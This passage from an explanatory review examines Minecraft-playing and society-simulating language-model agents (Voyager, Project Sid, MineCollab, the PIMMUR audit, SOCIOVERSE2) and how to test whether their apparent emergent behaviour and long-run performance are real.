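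Li and colleagues describe the agent as close to human level on many tasks. Ten volunteers attempted the same 67 tasks for comparison. On wooden items, the agent succeeded 98.6% of the time and the volunteers always did. The agent was far behind on iron items, succeeding 46.7% of the time to the volunteers' 86.0%. Both struggled with diamond items, where the agent succeeded 11.6% of the time and the volunteers 17.0%. Li and colleagues blame the model that controls the keyboard and mouse for the agent's weakness at building a house or fighting the ender dragon, the game's final boss.

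*MineLand* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator that limits what agents can see and hear, based on distance, direction and obstacles, and makes them need food and oxygen. Chat messages reach only agents within a certain distance. To learn what is happening behind a hill, an agent has to go there or ask somebody.

MineLand also lets a message interrupt an action. In Voyager, a program that takes five minutes to mine ore runs to the end even if someone speaks to the agent. MineLand divides such a program into steps of 50 to 200 milliseconds, and after each step the agent can continue with the old program or switch to a new one. This matters for simulating people, because a real person can stop digging to answer a neighbour. MineLand can run 64 or more agents on an ordinary desktop computer because it doesn't open a separate copy of the game for each one.

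### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

By October 2026, keyboard-and-mouse agents could do most short tasks but still failed at most long ones. HiSTEVE, the agent by Tang and colleagues, scored 85.0% on a test of 20 mining, fighting, crafting and smelting tasks. On a second, harder set of short tasks, it scored 37.4%, barely ahead of the best earlier agent's 36.8%.

Tang and colleagues also set 14 long tasks in which the agent received a goal but no list of steps. It reached 25.0% of the goals on average. Its best result was 42.9%, on tasks that required gathering resources and crafting something, but it reached only 14.3% when it had to recover from a setback. The agent can make an iron pickaxe from nothing, a task that takes a code-writing agent like Voyager at most a few dozen rounds of prompting.

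A round of training by trial and error raised the agent's success on the 20 short tasks from 65.1% to 80.7%, but left its success on the long ones at 14.3%. A better harness around the same keyboard-and-mouse model did help with the long tasks, raising success from 10.7% to 25.0%. In the simpler version, the model worked on each step for a fixed time before the planner took over again. The full harness checked whether the step was done, recorded only verified progress, and retried or replanned if something had gone wrong. With only 14 long tasks the figures are rough, but they suggest that an agent can play well minute by minute and still lose track of the job.

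Models have trouble telling from images when a step is finished. Tang and colleagues showed several models short sequences of game images and asked whether the agent had completed its task. Half the cases were finished, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 69.8% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, while a much smaller model trained only for this question scored 86.3%. Voyager's check was easier because the inventory was available as text.

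HiSTEVE's planner was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these results don't show the limit of what agents could do in 2026. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), which came out in the same month, announces a win with a much newer model from Google. Players usually count the game as beaten once they have killed the ender dragon. This is a different achievement from keeping a village going for weeks, because it has an end and doesn't require the agents to stay in character.

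### When an agent says one thing and does another

Voyager plays alone, so it can't mislead other agents about what it will do. Altera wanted its agents to talk and act at the same time, and *Project Sid* uses two invented agents, Abby and Bob, to explain why this is difficult. Abby has one module for talking and another for choosing actions, and each calls the language model separately. When Bob asks her for a pickaxe, the talking module produces the reply "Sure thing!", but the action module selects exploring. Bob might then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have.

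As with the villager's imaginary bagel, the mistake can carry over into later prompts. Bob may also tell a third agent that he has a pickaxe, so one agent's hallucination can spread through a group.

The simplest solution is to have the model produce the words and the action in the same reply. MINDcraft does this, and its prompt tells the model not to pretend to act. The agent should say that it will stop and add the stop command, instead of just answering "Sure, I've stopped". Altera considered this approach but argues that it doesn't scale to an agent that also has to control its gaze, facial expression and separate body parts.

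An agent that does everything in sequence is also slow to react. While it is planning its week, it can't run away from a monster or answer a human player who says hello.

### One request through PIANO

Altera's solution is an architecture called PIANO, short for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. It has ten modules, including memory, goal generation, social awareness, talking and skill execution, which run at the same time and at different speeds. Reflexes use small, fast neural networks that aren't language models, while setting a new goal takes slower reasoning. Some modules run only when needed. The social ones, for example, run when the agent is interacting with someone.

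The modules keep all their information in a shared agent state, which records what the agent currently knows and is doing. Each module reads from this state and writes its results back to it, so a slow module doesn't delay the others.

This alone wouldn't have helped Bob, because Abby's two modules could still have made different choices. PIANO therefore has one module, the cognitive controller, make all high-level decisions. The controller sees only the parts of the agent's state that an information bottleneck selects as relevant. This keeps the prompt focused and lets the builder decide what the controller must always take into account. To make an agent very sociable, for example, the builder can ensure that social information always reaches the controller. The controller then broadcasts its decision to the other modules, and the talking module has to generate its words with that decision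 in its prompt.

Based on Altera's description, Abby would handle Bob's request roughly as follows. She is digging when his message arrives, and she keeps digging while the slower modules process it. The memory module retrieves what she knows about Bob, and the social awareness module adds that he is friendly and seems to be in a hurry. The agent state also contains her inventory, which includes one spare pickaxe, and her current goal of collecting coal.

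The bottleneck passes on the request, the spare pickaxe, her opinion of Bob and her goal, and leaves out the weather and yesterday's conversation about sheep. The controller decides to give Bob the pickaxe. Its decision goes to the talking module, which has her say "Sure, here you are", and to the skill execution module, which has her walk over to him and drop the pickaxe. If the controller had decided to keep exploring, the talking module would have received that decision and should have generated a refusal.

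The action awareness module then compares the expected result with the actual one. Abby should now have one fewer pickaxe. If she still has both, perhaps because Bob had walked away, the module records that the handover failed, and the controller can try again. Without this step, the next prompt might describe the gift as complete because Abby said it was.

The design can still fail. If the bottleneck leaves out the inventory, the controller may decide to give away a pickaxe that Abby doesn't have, and her words and actions will then match, but the action will be impossible. The agent state can also change between the decision and the action, since all the modules keep running. Conditioning the talking module on a decision makes a contradiction less likely, but a language model can still fail to follow part of its prompt.

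A developer could measure how often agents fail to hand over items they promised by logging each promise and checking the receiver's inventory a minute later. Altera's tests of individual agents counted how many items the agents found, which is a less direct measure of this problem.

### How far the agents got on their own

For the first of these tests, Altera placed 25 agents in a Minecraft world with empty inventories, too far apart to meet, and told them to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes, each agent had found an average of 17 different items. Some had fewer than five, while the best had 30 to 40. Altera compares the best agents to a human player with some experience, although no people took part in the test.

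Most of this spread came from where the agents started. Some began above ground with plenty of resources, while others first had to find their way out of a cave. A single agent's result is therefore weak evidence about its architecture, though an average over 25 starting places is fairly informative. Comparisons between two designs are more reliable when both start in the same places.

Altera repeated the test five times, comparing the full architecture with a version that lacked the action awareness module and a baseline that kept only memory, skill execution and the cognitive controller. Agents with action awareness collected more items than agents without it. *Project Sid* shows the difference only in a graph and doesn't give a number. The result makes sense, since an agent that notices its furnace is empty can fix the problem, while one that wrongly believes it has smelted iron goes on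 to the next step and fails there.

The test doesn't show whether the controller solves the problem with Abby and Bob. The baseline had a controller too, so there was no version without one to compare it with. The agents also had nobody to talk to, so a mismatch between speech and action couldn't have hurt their performance.

In a longer test, 49 agents explored under the same conditions for four hours. Together they found about 320 different items, roughly a third of the 1,000 or so in the game, before the total levelled off. Altera reports that this happened reliably in repeated runs, though the published graph shows only one run. The agents found diamonds after about half an hour, so they weren't stuck at the stage of making better pickaxes.

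The line shows how many different items the 49 agents have found between them, so a flat stretch doesn't mean the agents got worse. An item adds to the total only the first time any agent finds it. Suppose every agent has 60 items after three hours and 80 after four, but another agent had already found each of the extra 20. The total would stay the same over that hour even though all 49 agents had made progress.

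The total can't fall, either. An agent that lost its tools and spent the last hour stuck in a hole would leave it unchanged. So the total could plateau whether agents were improving, holding steady or declining. A researcher could find out which by checking whether an agent takes longer to make the same item, or makes more errors along the way, late in the run than early on.

The agents most likely plateaued because the remaining items were beyond their abilities, which four more hours wouldn't have changed. Altera names the lack of vision and spatial reasoning as the agents' main limitation. They struggled to find their way around and couldn't build structures together. In its later village experiments, Altera told the agents in their prompt that they couldn't build.

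Altera's best agents collected more than 70 items, compared with Voyager's 63, but Altera warns against treating this as a win. Voyager's developers measured progress in rounds of prompting instead of time, which could favour either side. Two other differences favoured Voyager. Its agent received information about more of the blocks around it, which makes ore easier to find. It also got its whole inventory back when it died, so it could take more risks without losing tools that take a lot of work to replace.

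The underlying models differed as well. With the same architecture, Altera's agents reached this level only on GPT-4o, the newest model it tried. The year before, Wang and colleagues had found that Voyager discovered 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. A comparison between architectures is therefore hard to interpret unless both ran on the same model. An ablation avoids this problem by changing only the module and keeping the model the same.

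### When agents have to share a plan

An agent that does well alone may still work poorly with others. White and colleagues tested this with MineCollab, a set of tasks in MINDcraft for teams of two to five agents. In the cooking tasks, agents gather ingredients and make a meal. In the crafting tasks, they start with different materials and must make an item such as a bookshelf. In the construction tasks, they build from a blueprint, and one agent might be able to use only stone and another only wood.

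The tasks are short. Successful cooking and crafting runs took about 20 to 30 steps on average, and construction about 110. MINDcraft's ready-made commands also handle walking, mining and handing over items. Agents therefore avoid most small technical problems, so failures are more likely to come from planning or teamwork.

| Model | Crafting | Cooking | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
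| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| The same small model after training on successful runs | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Crafting and cooking are scored by the share of tasks the team completed, and construction by how closely the building matches the blueprint. The small model improved a lot after training on examples from the larger Llama, and overtook it at crafting. At least some of its earlier weakness therefore came from a lack of training on this kind of task.

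Success at cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five, even though a larger team can divide up the work. Two agents might both make the rabbit stew, use up the milk needed for the cake, or wait for the same furnace. In construction, one agent would lay a row of stone blocks and another would tear it out.

To find out how much of the problem was communication, White and colleagues hid part of the plan from agents. In a version of the cooking task called *Hell's Kitchen*, each of two agents has the recipe the other needs, so they have to ask each other. For example, the agent that has to bake a cake has the recipe for a baked potato. In the crafting version, an agent can't see the steps for making the item and has to get them from a teammate.

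Every model did worse when it had to share the plan in words. The paper reports a loss of up to 15% in its abstract but more than 15% in its main text. Either is a large loss for information that would fit in a short message. Some agents never asked for the missing steps, and others received them but didn't carry them out. A better memory might help with the second failure, but it wouldn't help an agent that doesn't realise its teammate has information it lacks.

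The prompt may have contributed to the problem. It includes worked examples of good teamwork, and in one of them two agents want to make a stone pickaxe. The first agent checks its inventory and finds ten oak logs, and the second has ten stones. The first then offers to hand over "the stones", which it doesn't have, and the second thanks it. This mistake is similar to Bob's imaginary pickaxe, but it appears in an example that the model is supposed to imitate. Developers can catch such mistakes by running the examples in the game first, where the command to hand over the stones would fail.

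## Setting up a society and checking what its behaviour shows

The teams in MineCollab had a meal to cook or a wall to build. A simulated society has no such task, and researchers run one to see what its members do when left alone. They most hope to find emergence, a pattern in the group that nobody wrote into its members. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, give the example of a flock of starlings, which moves as one although no bird leads it and each responds only to its neighbours.

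Social scientists have looked for emergence in computer models since the early 1970s. In Thomas Schelling's model of a town, a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group, and the town ends up far more segregated than the households' mild preferences would suggest. Schelling's rule fits in one sentence, so anyone can confirm that it doesn't mention segregated towns. Checking a language model is harder because the prompt may run to several pages and the training text contains a great deal about segregation, including Schelling's work.

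### What a designer decides in advance

Before a run starts, the designer chooses the personas, any shared goal, the rules, how scarce resources are, and who can hear whom. Any one of these choices can produce the behaviour being studied by itself. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the agents in Marta's village will become generous.

| Choice | A setting that produces generosity by itself |
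|---|---|
| Personas | Half the villagers "love to share" |
| Shared goal | "Make sure that nobody goes hungry" |
| Rules | Agents can give food away but can't sell it |
| Scarcity | There is so much food that a gift costs nothing |
| Who can hear whom | Every prompt lists who is hungry and who has given what |

A designer can't avoid these choices, because a village needs some food supply and some way for the agents to talk. But the designer can change one setting at a time and see whether the agents are still generous.

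### A society small enough to take apart

Hansen and colleagues set up the Energy Society, in which five agents answer exam questions to earn energy. In each of 30 rounds, an agent can attempt a question, give energy away or do nothing. The researchers compared six versions of the society, testing each with a selfish goal and with a shared goal, and used the same five random draws of questions throughout.

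One sentence in the prompt sets the agents' goal. In the basic version, agents with the goal of maximising their own energy gave none away. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, one agent spent 29% of its actions on gifts, and three others spent 3% to 13%. Nearly all the gifts went to the two agents with the largest models, which kept running out of energy and could restart only if another agent gave them some.

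Someone who saw only the runs with the shared goal might report that altruism had emerged. But the gifts depended on the price of thinking as well as on the goal. Each call to the model costs an agent

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √size

where size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. An agent with nine billion parameters therefore pays 1.5 times as much per token as one with four billion. When Hansen and colleagues took size out of the formula, every token became at least twice as cheap, no agent ran out of energy, and nobody gave anything away under either goal.

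The gifts didn't serve the shared goal very well, either. The two agents that received most of them earned back less than half the energy they spent. Two of the small agents, which had always survived under the selfish goal, now sometimes shut down.

A single change can have several effects. When the researchers removed the step in which agents recommend actions to one another before choosing, agents clashed (picked the same question and risked splitting the reward) about 21 times per run. With the discussion step, they had clashed about 13 times under the selfish goal and 9 times under the shared one. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discussion is vital for coordination, but removing it also saved energy, so more agents stayed active and could get in one another's way. In the version where tokens used little energy, all five agents stayed active and could still talk, and they clashed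 19 to 20 times per run.

A society of five small models answering exam questions reveals little about people, but it is simple enough that a reader can trace an odd result to a line in the prompt or a number in a formula.

### Jobs in a Minecraft village

Altera's experiments for *Project Sid* took place in a much richer world, which makes them more lifelike but harder to interpret. In one, 30 agents lived in a village for 20 minutes. They all had the same personality and goal, to survive together and create an efficient village. Their memories already contained the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ores.

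Nobody assigned the agents jobs. Each agent kept writing itself new goals, and after the run GPT-4o read these goals five at a time and inferred a role from each set. In three runs with PIANO's social awareness module, which helps an agent track what others are doing, the agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept their roles. Without the module, the agents' roles were similar to one another and kept changing.

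Altera measured the variety of roles as entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of agents in each role. In base 2, entropy is zero if all 30 agents are farmers and about 2.6 if they split evenly into six roles.

Altera's published prompt for writing goals explains part of the result. It lists what other people are doing, then instructs the agent to keep its current goal unless it has none or has already achieved it, so an agent that starts farming will tend to remain a farmer. The agents without the social module changed roles, so if they received the same instruction, it can't be the whole explanation. Altera doesn't specify whether they received it.

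A role is also only a label for a set of goals. Altera's example of an engineer is an agent that wrote the same plan for a semi-automated farm five times in a row, and Altera concedes that "farmer" would fit too.

The match between roles and actions is better evidence. Artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and guards crafted fences. Most actions were largely confined to one role. These agents acted on the goals they had written, unlike Abby, who promised Bob a pickaxe but went exploring instead.

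Some agents became scouts and strategists when Altera changed the shared goal to creating a military society, and curators and collectors when the goal was an artistic village. The stated goal therefore strongly influences which jobs exist. The experiment supports the claim that agents divide up the work when they know what their neighbours are doing and tend to do the same things when they don't, which is narrower than the claim that professions emerge. Altera doesn't report whether dividing the work produced more food or tools.

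### A tax law and a vote

In the tax experiment, a law required 25 agents to put 20% of their inventory into a community chest. Every two minutes they received a signal and had 20 seconds to pay. Three other agents, the influencers, campaigned for or against taxes. Five minutes into the 20-minute run, the agents gave their opinions of the law. An election manager, also a language-model agent, turned these opinions into amendments, the taxpayers voted, and the new law took effect at the halfway point.

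In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new law set a tax rate of 5–10%, and average payments fell from about 20% to 9%. Payments fell across the four runs with anti-tax influencers and rose across the four with pro-tax influencers.

The taxpayers voted for the new rate but didn't come up with it. The persona Altera published for Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, includes the opinion that the rate should be around 5–10%. The prompt that collected the agents' opinions also included questions about what should change and what limited them, which assumes that something should change. Every run had three influencers on one side, so the runs can't show what the taxpayers would have decided by themselves.

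Altera's best control repeated the experiment with the same kinds of influencers but froze the constitution, so the law stayed the same whatever the agents wanted. Payments didn't change, which suggests that the influencers had affected what agents paid by changing the law rather than directly. In a third version, which lacked several of PIANO's modules, payments rose after the vote whichever side the influencers were on.

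The agents' obedience is less like human behaviour than it looks, because many people would have kept their goods instead of paying. No police enforced the payments, and an agent that gathered nothing new would have had only about a third of its goods left after five payments of 20%. The agents may have paid because they received the law as text, and language models tend to follow instructions.

### Twenty priests among 500 agents

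The religion experiment was a single run of 500 agents that lasted two and a half hours. About 200 lived in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Altera made 20 of the agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and placed them all in the town of Meadowbrook. In the published example of a priest's persona, the priest can't help inviting others to join and is determined to convert as many people as possible.

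Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that told a priest it didn't believe in the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert, and one planning a pasta dinner would count as an indirect convert. Both groups were still growing after two hours, but agents could only move from indirect to direct, never back down, so the total couldn't fall even if every agent lost interest.

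Altera measured how far the religion's words spread, which is useful, and traced where each convert had first heard them. But the priests' zeal came from their personas, so the run can't show that a religion would arise without it.

Altera tracked other popular topics in the same run. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed the environment, while those in Clearwater preferred to talk about pranks. Each town had about 33 agents, and a language model had generated their personalities at random, so a few keen environmentalists could account for the difference. The 500 agents influenced one another and so weren't 500 independent tests, which means only more runs could show whether that was the cause.

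A language model also generated the list of topics. One entry is "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", in which agents fixate on oak logs. It appears in a list of cultural trends, although the model's output described it as an error pattern.

*Project Sid* advertises societies of more than 1,000 agents, but those runs were overloaded and Altera didn't analyse them. Two claims about the project, that its agents adopted gems as a currency and that its priests bribed people to convert, don't appear in the technical report. Even if agents did trade in gems, that would be weak evidence that they had invented money, because Altera's example priest started with 16 diamonds and Minecraft's villagers already trade in emeralds.

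### The best case for Project Sid

Altera's agents lack innate drives such as survival, curiosity and a need for community. They also run on models trained on existing human knowledge, so Altera says they can't show how a society would invent democracy or money for the first time.

The experiments are more convincing as engineering. To live among people, agents need to stick with a job, notice that a law has changed and pass on news, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether these abilities emerged or came from a prompt. Altera also compared its full architecture with reduced versions.

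Altera made one such comparison in the run of 50 agents over 12 game days. A language model rated how likeable each agent was, based on its traits, and how likeable the others found it, based on their notes. For each extra point of likeability, the others' opinion rose by 0.37 points with the social modules and by 0.16 without them. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but the figures appear to come from one run of each version.

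In a smaller test, which Altera repeated six times, a chef had to hand out a limited supply of food to four hungry characters. He gave more to those he felt valued him most. The task, as Altera describes it, didn't require him to favour anyone, so this comes closer to emergence than the spread of the religion does.

### An audit of 576 simulations

Altera's experiments aren't unusual in building in part of the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, audits 576 simulations from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements:

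- Profile: the agents differ from one another.
- Interaction: they respond to what other agents actually do.
- Memory: they remember earlier rounds.
- Minimal control: the prompt doesn't push them towards the result.
- Unawareness: the model doesn't recognise the experiment.
- Realism: the researchers compare the outcome with data on real people.

At least 91.1% of the simulations failed one or more of these requirements, and only 14 met all six. To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer the experiment and its expected outcome. The models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the textbook result.

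The same six models also checked the prompts for steering and flagged 50.6% of them. This figure is rough because, in a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag ordinary personality traits that the judges considered legitimate.

In an earlier pilot with 39 papers, older models recognised the purpose in 50.8% of cases. *The PIMMUR Principles* takes the increase as a sign that more capable models make worse participants. That is plausible, but the two samples contained different studies, which could also have affected the rates.

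The audit includes ten open-ended societies. Of those with enough information to judge, 87.5% passed the test for recognition, probably because they don't copy a textbook experiment. Only 37.5% passed the test for steering, and none compared its results with real people. A leading prompt is therefore a bigger worry for a Minecraft village than a model inferring the hypothesis.

The auditors also reran five published experiments after changing the parts they considered faulty.

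| Experiment | What the auditors changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | The share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt | "Balanced" groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to repeat the message as accurately as possible | The message changed faster |
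| Following the crowd | Agents heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a count of votes | Agents followed the majority less |
| Growth of friendships | Agents chose friends by talking to them instead of by their number of friends | A few agents still had far more friends than the rest |

In the experiment on friends and enemies, a group is balanced if, for example, two friends share an enemy. The original prompt described the relationships so clearly that agents often named balance theory in their reasoning. With the revised prompt, an agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other typically noted the imbalance but stayed friends with both.

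According to the abstract, effects like these "often vanish or reverse", but "shrink" is more accurate for the first two experiments. The auditors chose studies that had published their code and already had a known flaw, so these five studies don't show how often published results would fail.

Removing the instruction to show bias does not necessarily make the agents' behaviour more humanlike. Without it, agents rejected a false story about hurricanes at the equator by reasoning from basic geography, which a language model may know better than many people who read fake news.

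*The PIMMUR Principles* allows giving agents a trait if the trait is part of the research question. By that standard, Altera's simulation is a fair way to study how a message spreads from 20 zealous priests.

### Comparing agents with the people they represent

Joon Sung Park, who led the work on Smallville, has also compared agents with real people, working with another team. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took a long survey on politics, religion, family and other subjects, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model different amounts of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers.

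| Source of the answer | Matches the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Model with age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

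People agree with their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so researchers often report a model's score as a share of that. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), for example, quotes 85% for agents built from interviews, and the figures in the table give 87%. But always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. A more informative score is the share of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency that an agent closes. Agents built from interviews close half of the gap, and agents built from both interviews and survey answers close two-thirds.

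A person's paragraph about themselves closes almost none of the gap. Most agents in simulated societies have a persona of about that length, often an invented one. A short persona can make a character distinctive, but this result suggests it does little to help a model predict what a particular person thinks.

Societies depend on what people do as well as on what they think, but even the interviews didn't help the model predict what participants did. They played five games with real money, in which they could share, trust or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.27 with basic facts and 0.28 with the interview. Predicting the average choice for everyone would also have been off by 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

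Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on both the participants and their simulated versions. The simulations were good at ranking the experiments by effect size, but they exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 when given basic facts about the participants and 4.9 when given interviews and surveys. A researcher who used these estimates to choose the sample size for a real experiment would recruit too few people.

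Given only basic facts about a person, the model matched the answer from a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and the actual person's answer 61% of the time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which summarises several reviews of the field, similarly notes that simulated people tend towards an "average persona" and that most studies that check for variety find less of it than in human populations.

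All these tests concern one person at a time, so a good score is still weak evidence about a whole village.

### Checking a whole society

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations of groups and found that many researchers judged them by whether the behaviour looked plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected to the process they wanted to explain. Even a close match between a simulated outcome and a real one doesn't show that the process is right, because different kinds of individual behaviour can produce the same group pattern.

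Models with hand-written rules have the same problem, and Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make it worse. Nobody can say exactly why a language model gave a particular answer, and it may give a different one next time. It may also exaggerate stereotypes or repeat findings from its training text.

Researchers can test a simulated society by comparing it with an older model they already understand. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took ten classical models, including Schelling's, and replaced their decision rules with language models. It scored each run by how closely it matched the original model's average result, with 1 as a perfect match. Runs of the original models averaged 0.911 rather than 1 because chance makes them differ. The three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900.

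So a language model can replace the rules of a classical model almost perfectly. But the classical models are simplifications, and matching them doesn't make an agent more like a person. They are also famous, so the language models may have matched them by drawing on descriptions in their training data.

Zhang and colleagues then tested their agents on real data from Chicago. They started from the 2010 census, moved 15% of the simulated households at random, and let the agents decide where to live. The random moves lowered segregation between Black and white residents from 0.835 to 0.716 on a standard index that runs from 0 to 1. After 15 steps the index had risen to 0.782, so the agents had undone a little over half of the change. Five models with hand-written rules didn't match the whole pattern as well. The two that came closest to the census figure for Black and white residents, or overshot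 it, produced too much segregation between Asian and white residents.

Zhang and colleagues had still built much of this result into the simulation. They gave each type of household an ideal share of neighbours from its own group, taken from published research. When they removed race from the prompt, segregation fell instead of rising. They also limited how many households could move and where, and without these limits the simulation overshot the census figures. The test shows that agents with realistic preferences and limits drift back towards a real pattern, but it can't show that they would have produced that pattern from scratch.

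A third test in *SOCIOVERSE2* uses results from an earlier study to follow opinions over time. It simulates a week of Twitter reactions to each of three American controversies. Language models play 300 influential users, while 700 ordinary users follow simple rules. Adding the language models brought the simulated course of opinion closer to the real one in all 15 comparisons. In the MeToo case, the best correlation with the real course rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

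The scores for individual users need to be compared with a simple baseline. The language models matched the real users' stance on MeToo 96.8% of the time, but their F1 score, which also reflects how well they identified the rarer stances, was only 0.34. If that score weights the three stances equally, a program that always guessed the most common one would get about 0.33.

### Checks for a reader

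- Read the prompts and look for the result in them. If the researchers haven't published their prompts, treat any claim of emergence as unproven.
- See whether the researchers removed the most suspicious line or setting and ran the simulation again.
- Think of something the measure would count by mistake, such as a pasta dinner.
- Count the runs instead of the agents.
- Give the prompt to a recent model and ask which experiment it comes from.
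- Check whether the comparison is with real people or with another model, and whether it covers what people do or only what they say.
- Compare the score with that of a simple guess, such as the most common answer.
- Compare the length of the run with the claim. Twenty minutes in a village can show that agents choose different jobs, but not that they will still be doing them next week.

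## Testing whether agents keep working

An agent can do its job well on the first day and fail at the same job two weeks later, even though nobody has changed its model, prompt or tools. By then its memory is longer, its surroundings are different, and the effects of its earlier mistakes may remain. To test whether agents keep making progress, researchers have to detect any decline and then work out what caused it.

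### What a decline looks like

Suppose Marta has agreed to lay track every morning and to give Tomas 20 rails by Friday. If her performance starts to decline, the run's log may show it in any of four ways.

| Sign | What Marta does | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | Opens the same empty chest nine times | Failed actions that she tries again although nothing has changed |
| Forgotten commitments | Lets Friday pass without giving Tomas any rails | Promises she keeps by their deadline |
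| False beliefs | Reports that the line reaches the harbour, though 40 blocks are missing | Statements that contradict the state of the game |
| Talk in place of work | Discusses the railway all day and lays no track | Actions that change the world, as a share of all her actions |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes how programming agents repeated themselves more as their conversations grew longer. They reread files, retried failed calls and wrote redundant summaries, which left less of the context window for useful material.

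Interpreting these counts takes some judgement. A miner hits stone for hours because mining requires it, and an agent stops laying track when its railway is finished. Running totals, such as Altera's item count, can't fall, so they don't help show whether agents are still working.

### Ruling out a harder world and bad luck

Marta may lay less track in week three because she has got worse at the job, because she has used up the nearby iron, or because she happened to fall down a hole. To tell these apart, the researcher can give her the same small probe task at fixed times, such as making a stone pickaxe within ten minutes, starting with an empty inventory, on days 1, 8 and 15.

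It is best to run the probe in a copy of the village, because Marta would otherwise remember earlier probes and might improve with practice. The researcher saves the world and Marta's memory at noon on day 15, runs the probe on the copy and then deletes the copy. Running the probe on twenty copies of the same moment also shows how much the result varies by chance.

The researcher then puts a fresh agent, with Marta's persona but none of the memories she has gained since day 1, into the same day-15 village. If the fresh agent succeeds where Marta fails, the problem lies in what she has accumulated. The researcher also runs a simple script that follows fixed steps to the pickaxe. If the script also does worse than on day 1, the world or the server is at least part of the cause, because the script itself hasn't changed. The script also shows whether the job needs a language model.

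The success rates in this table are invented. The script succeeds 95% of the time on day 1.

| Marta, day 1 | Marta, day 15 | Fresh agent, day 15 | Script, day 15 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 95% | Marta has declined |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 55% | The village has become harder |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% | Some of both |

The fresh agent's one disadvantage is that it doesn't know where anything is. Marta may remember where the last trees are, which could raise her score to the fresh agent's level and hide a decline. Giving the fresh agent a map makes the comparison fairer.

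Copies of one run can't replace repeated runs, because they share its history. If an agent got stuck on day 14, every copy made after that day starts out stuck. To measure how often agents collapse, the researcher has to repeat the whole run from day 1, and a handful of repeats gives only a rough estimate. If agents collapse in three runs out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate goes from about 23% to 88%.

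### Accuracy and recovery

Two calculations with invented rates illustrate why long runs are hard. Suppose first that at every step an agent has a 0.1% chance of making an error it can't undo, such as dropping its only tools into lava. The chance that it is still intact after 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 37% of such agents get that far. Fewer than 2% would be intact after 4,000 steps, about as many as each of the two busy Emergence World agents took in 15 days.

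Now suppose that errors are ten times as common, at 1% per step, but that an agent with an error has a 5% chance of repairing it at each step. If *p* is the share of agents in working order, the share settles where breakdowns and repairs balance:

0.01 × *p* = 0.05 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.05 / 0.06 ≈ 0.83

The share of error-prone agents in working order falls from 100% to about 84% within 50 steps and then stays near 83% however long the run lasts. After about 180 steps, these agents, which can recover, are more likely to be in working order than the careful agents that can't.

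Recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy. Halving the error rate would raise the share to 91%, and so would doubling the repair rate.

The calculation assumes that the two rates never change, that each step is independent, and that one repair fixes everything. It also assumes that every error can be repaired, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If one error in a hundred is permanent, only about 36% of the agents are working after 10,000 steps, or roughly five weeks at the pace of those two Emergence World agents.

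Real agents seem to do worse than the second calculation suggests. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks of different lengths, such as tracking account balances or following a chain of links. On the long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error.

A short test can miss failures that appear only in longer tasks. On the chain of links, the model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight, but only 13% of the time with sixteen. If its error rate per link had stayed constant, its result for eight links would imply about 76% for sixteen. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also uses sets of related tasks with increasing numbers of steps to find where agents fail.

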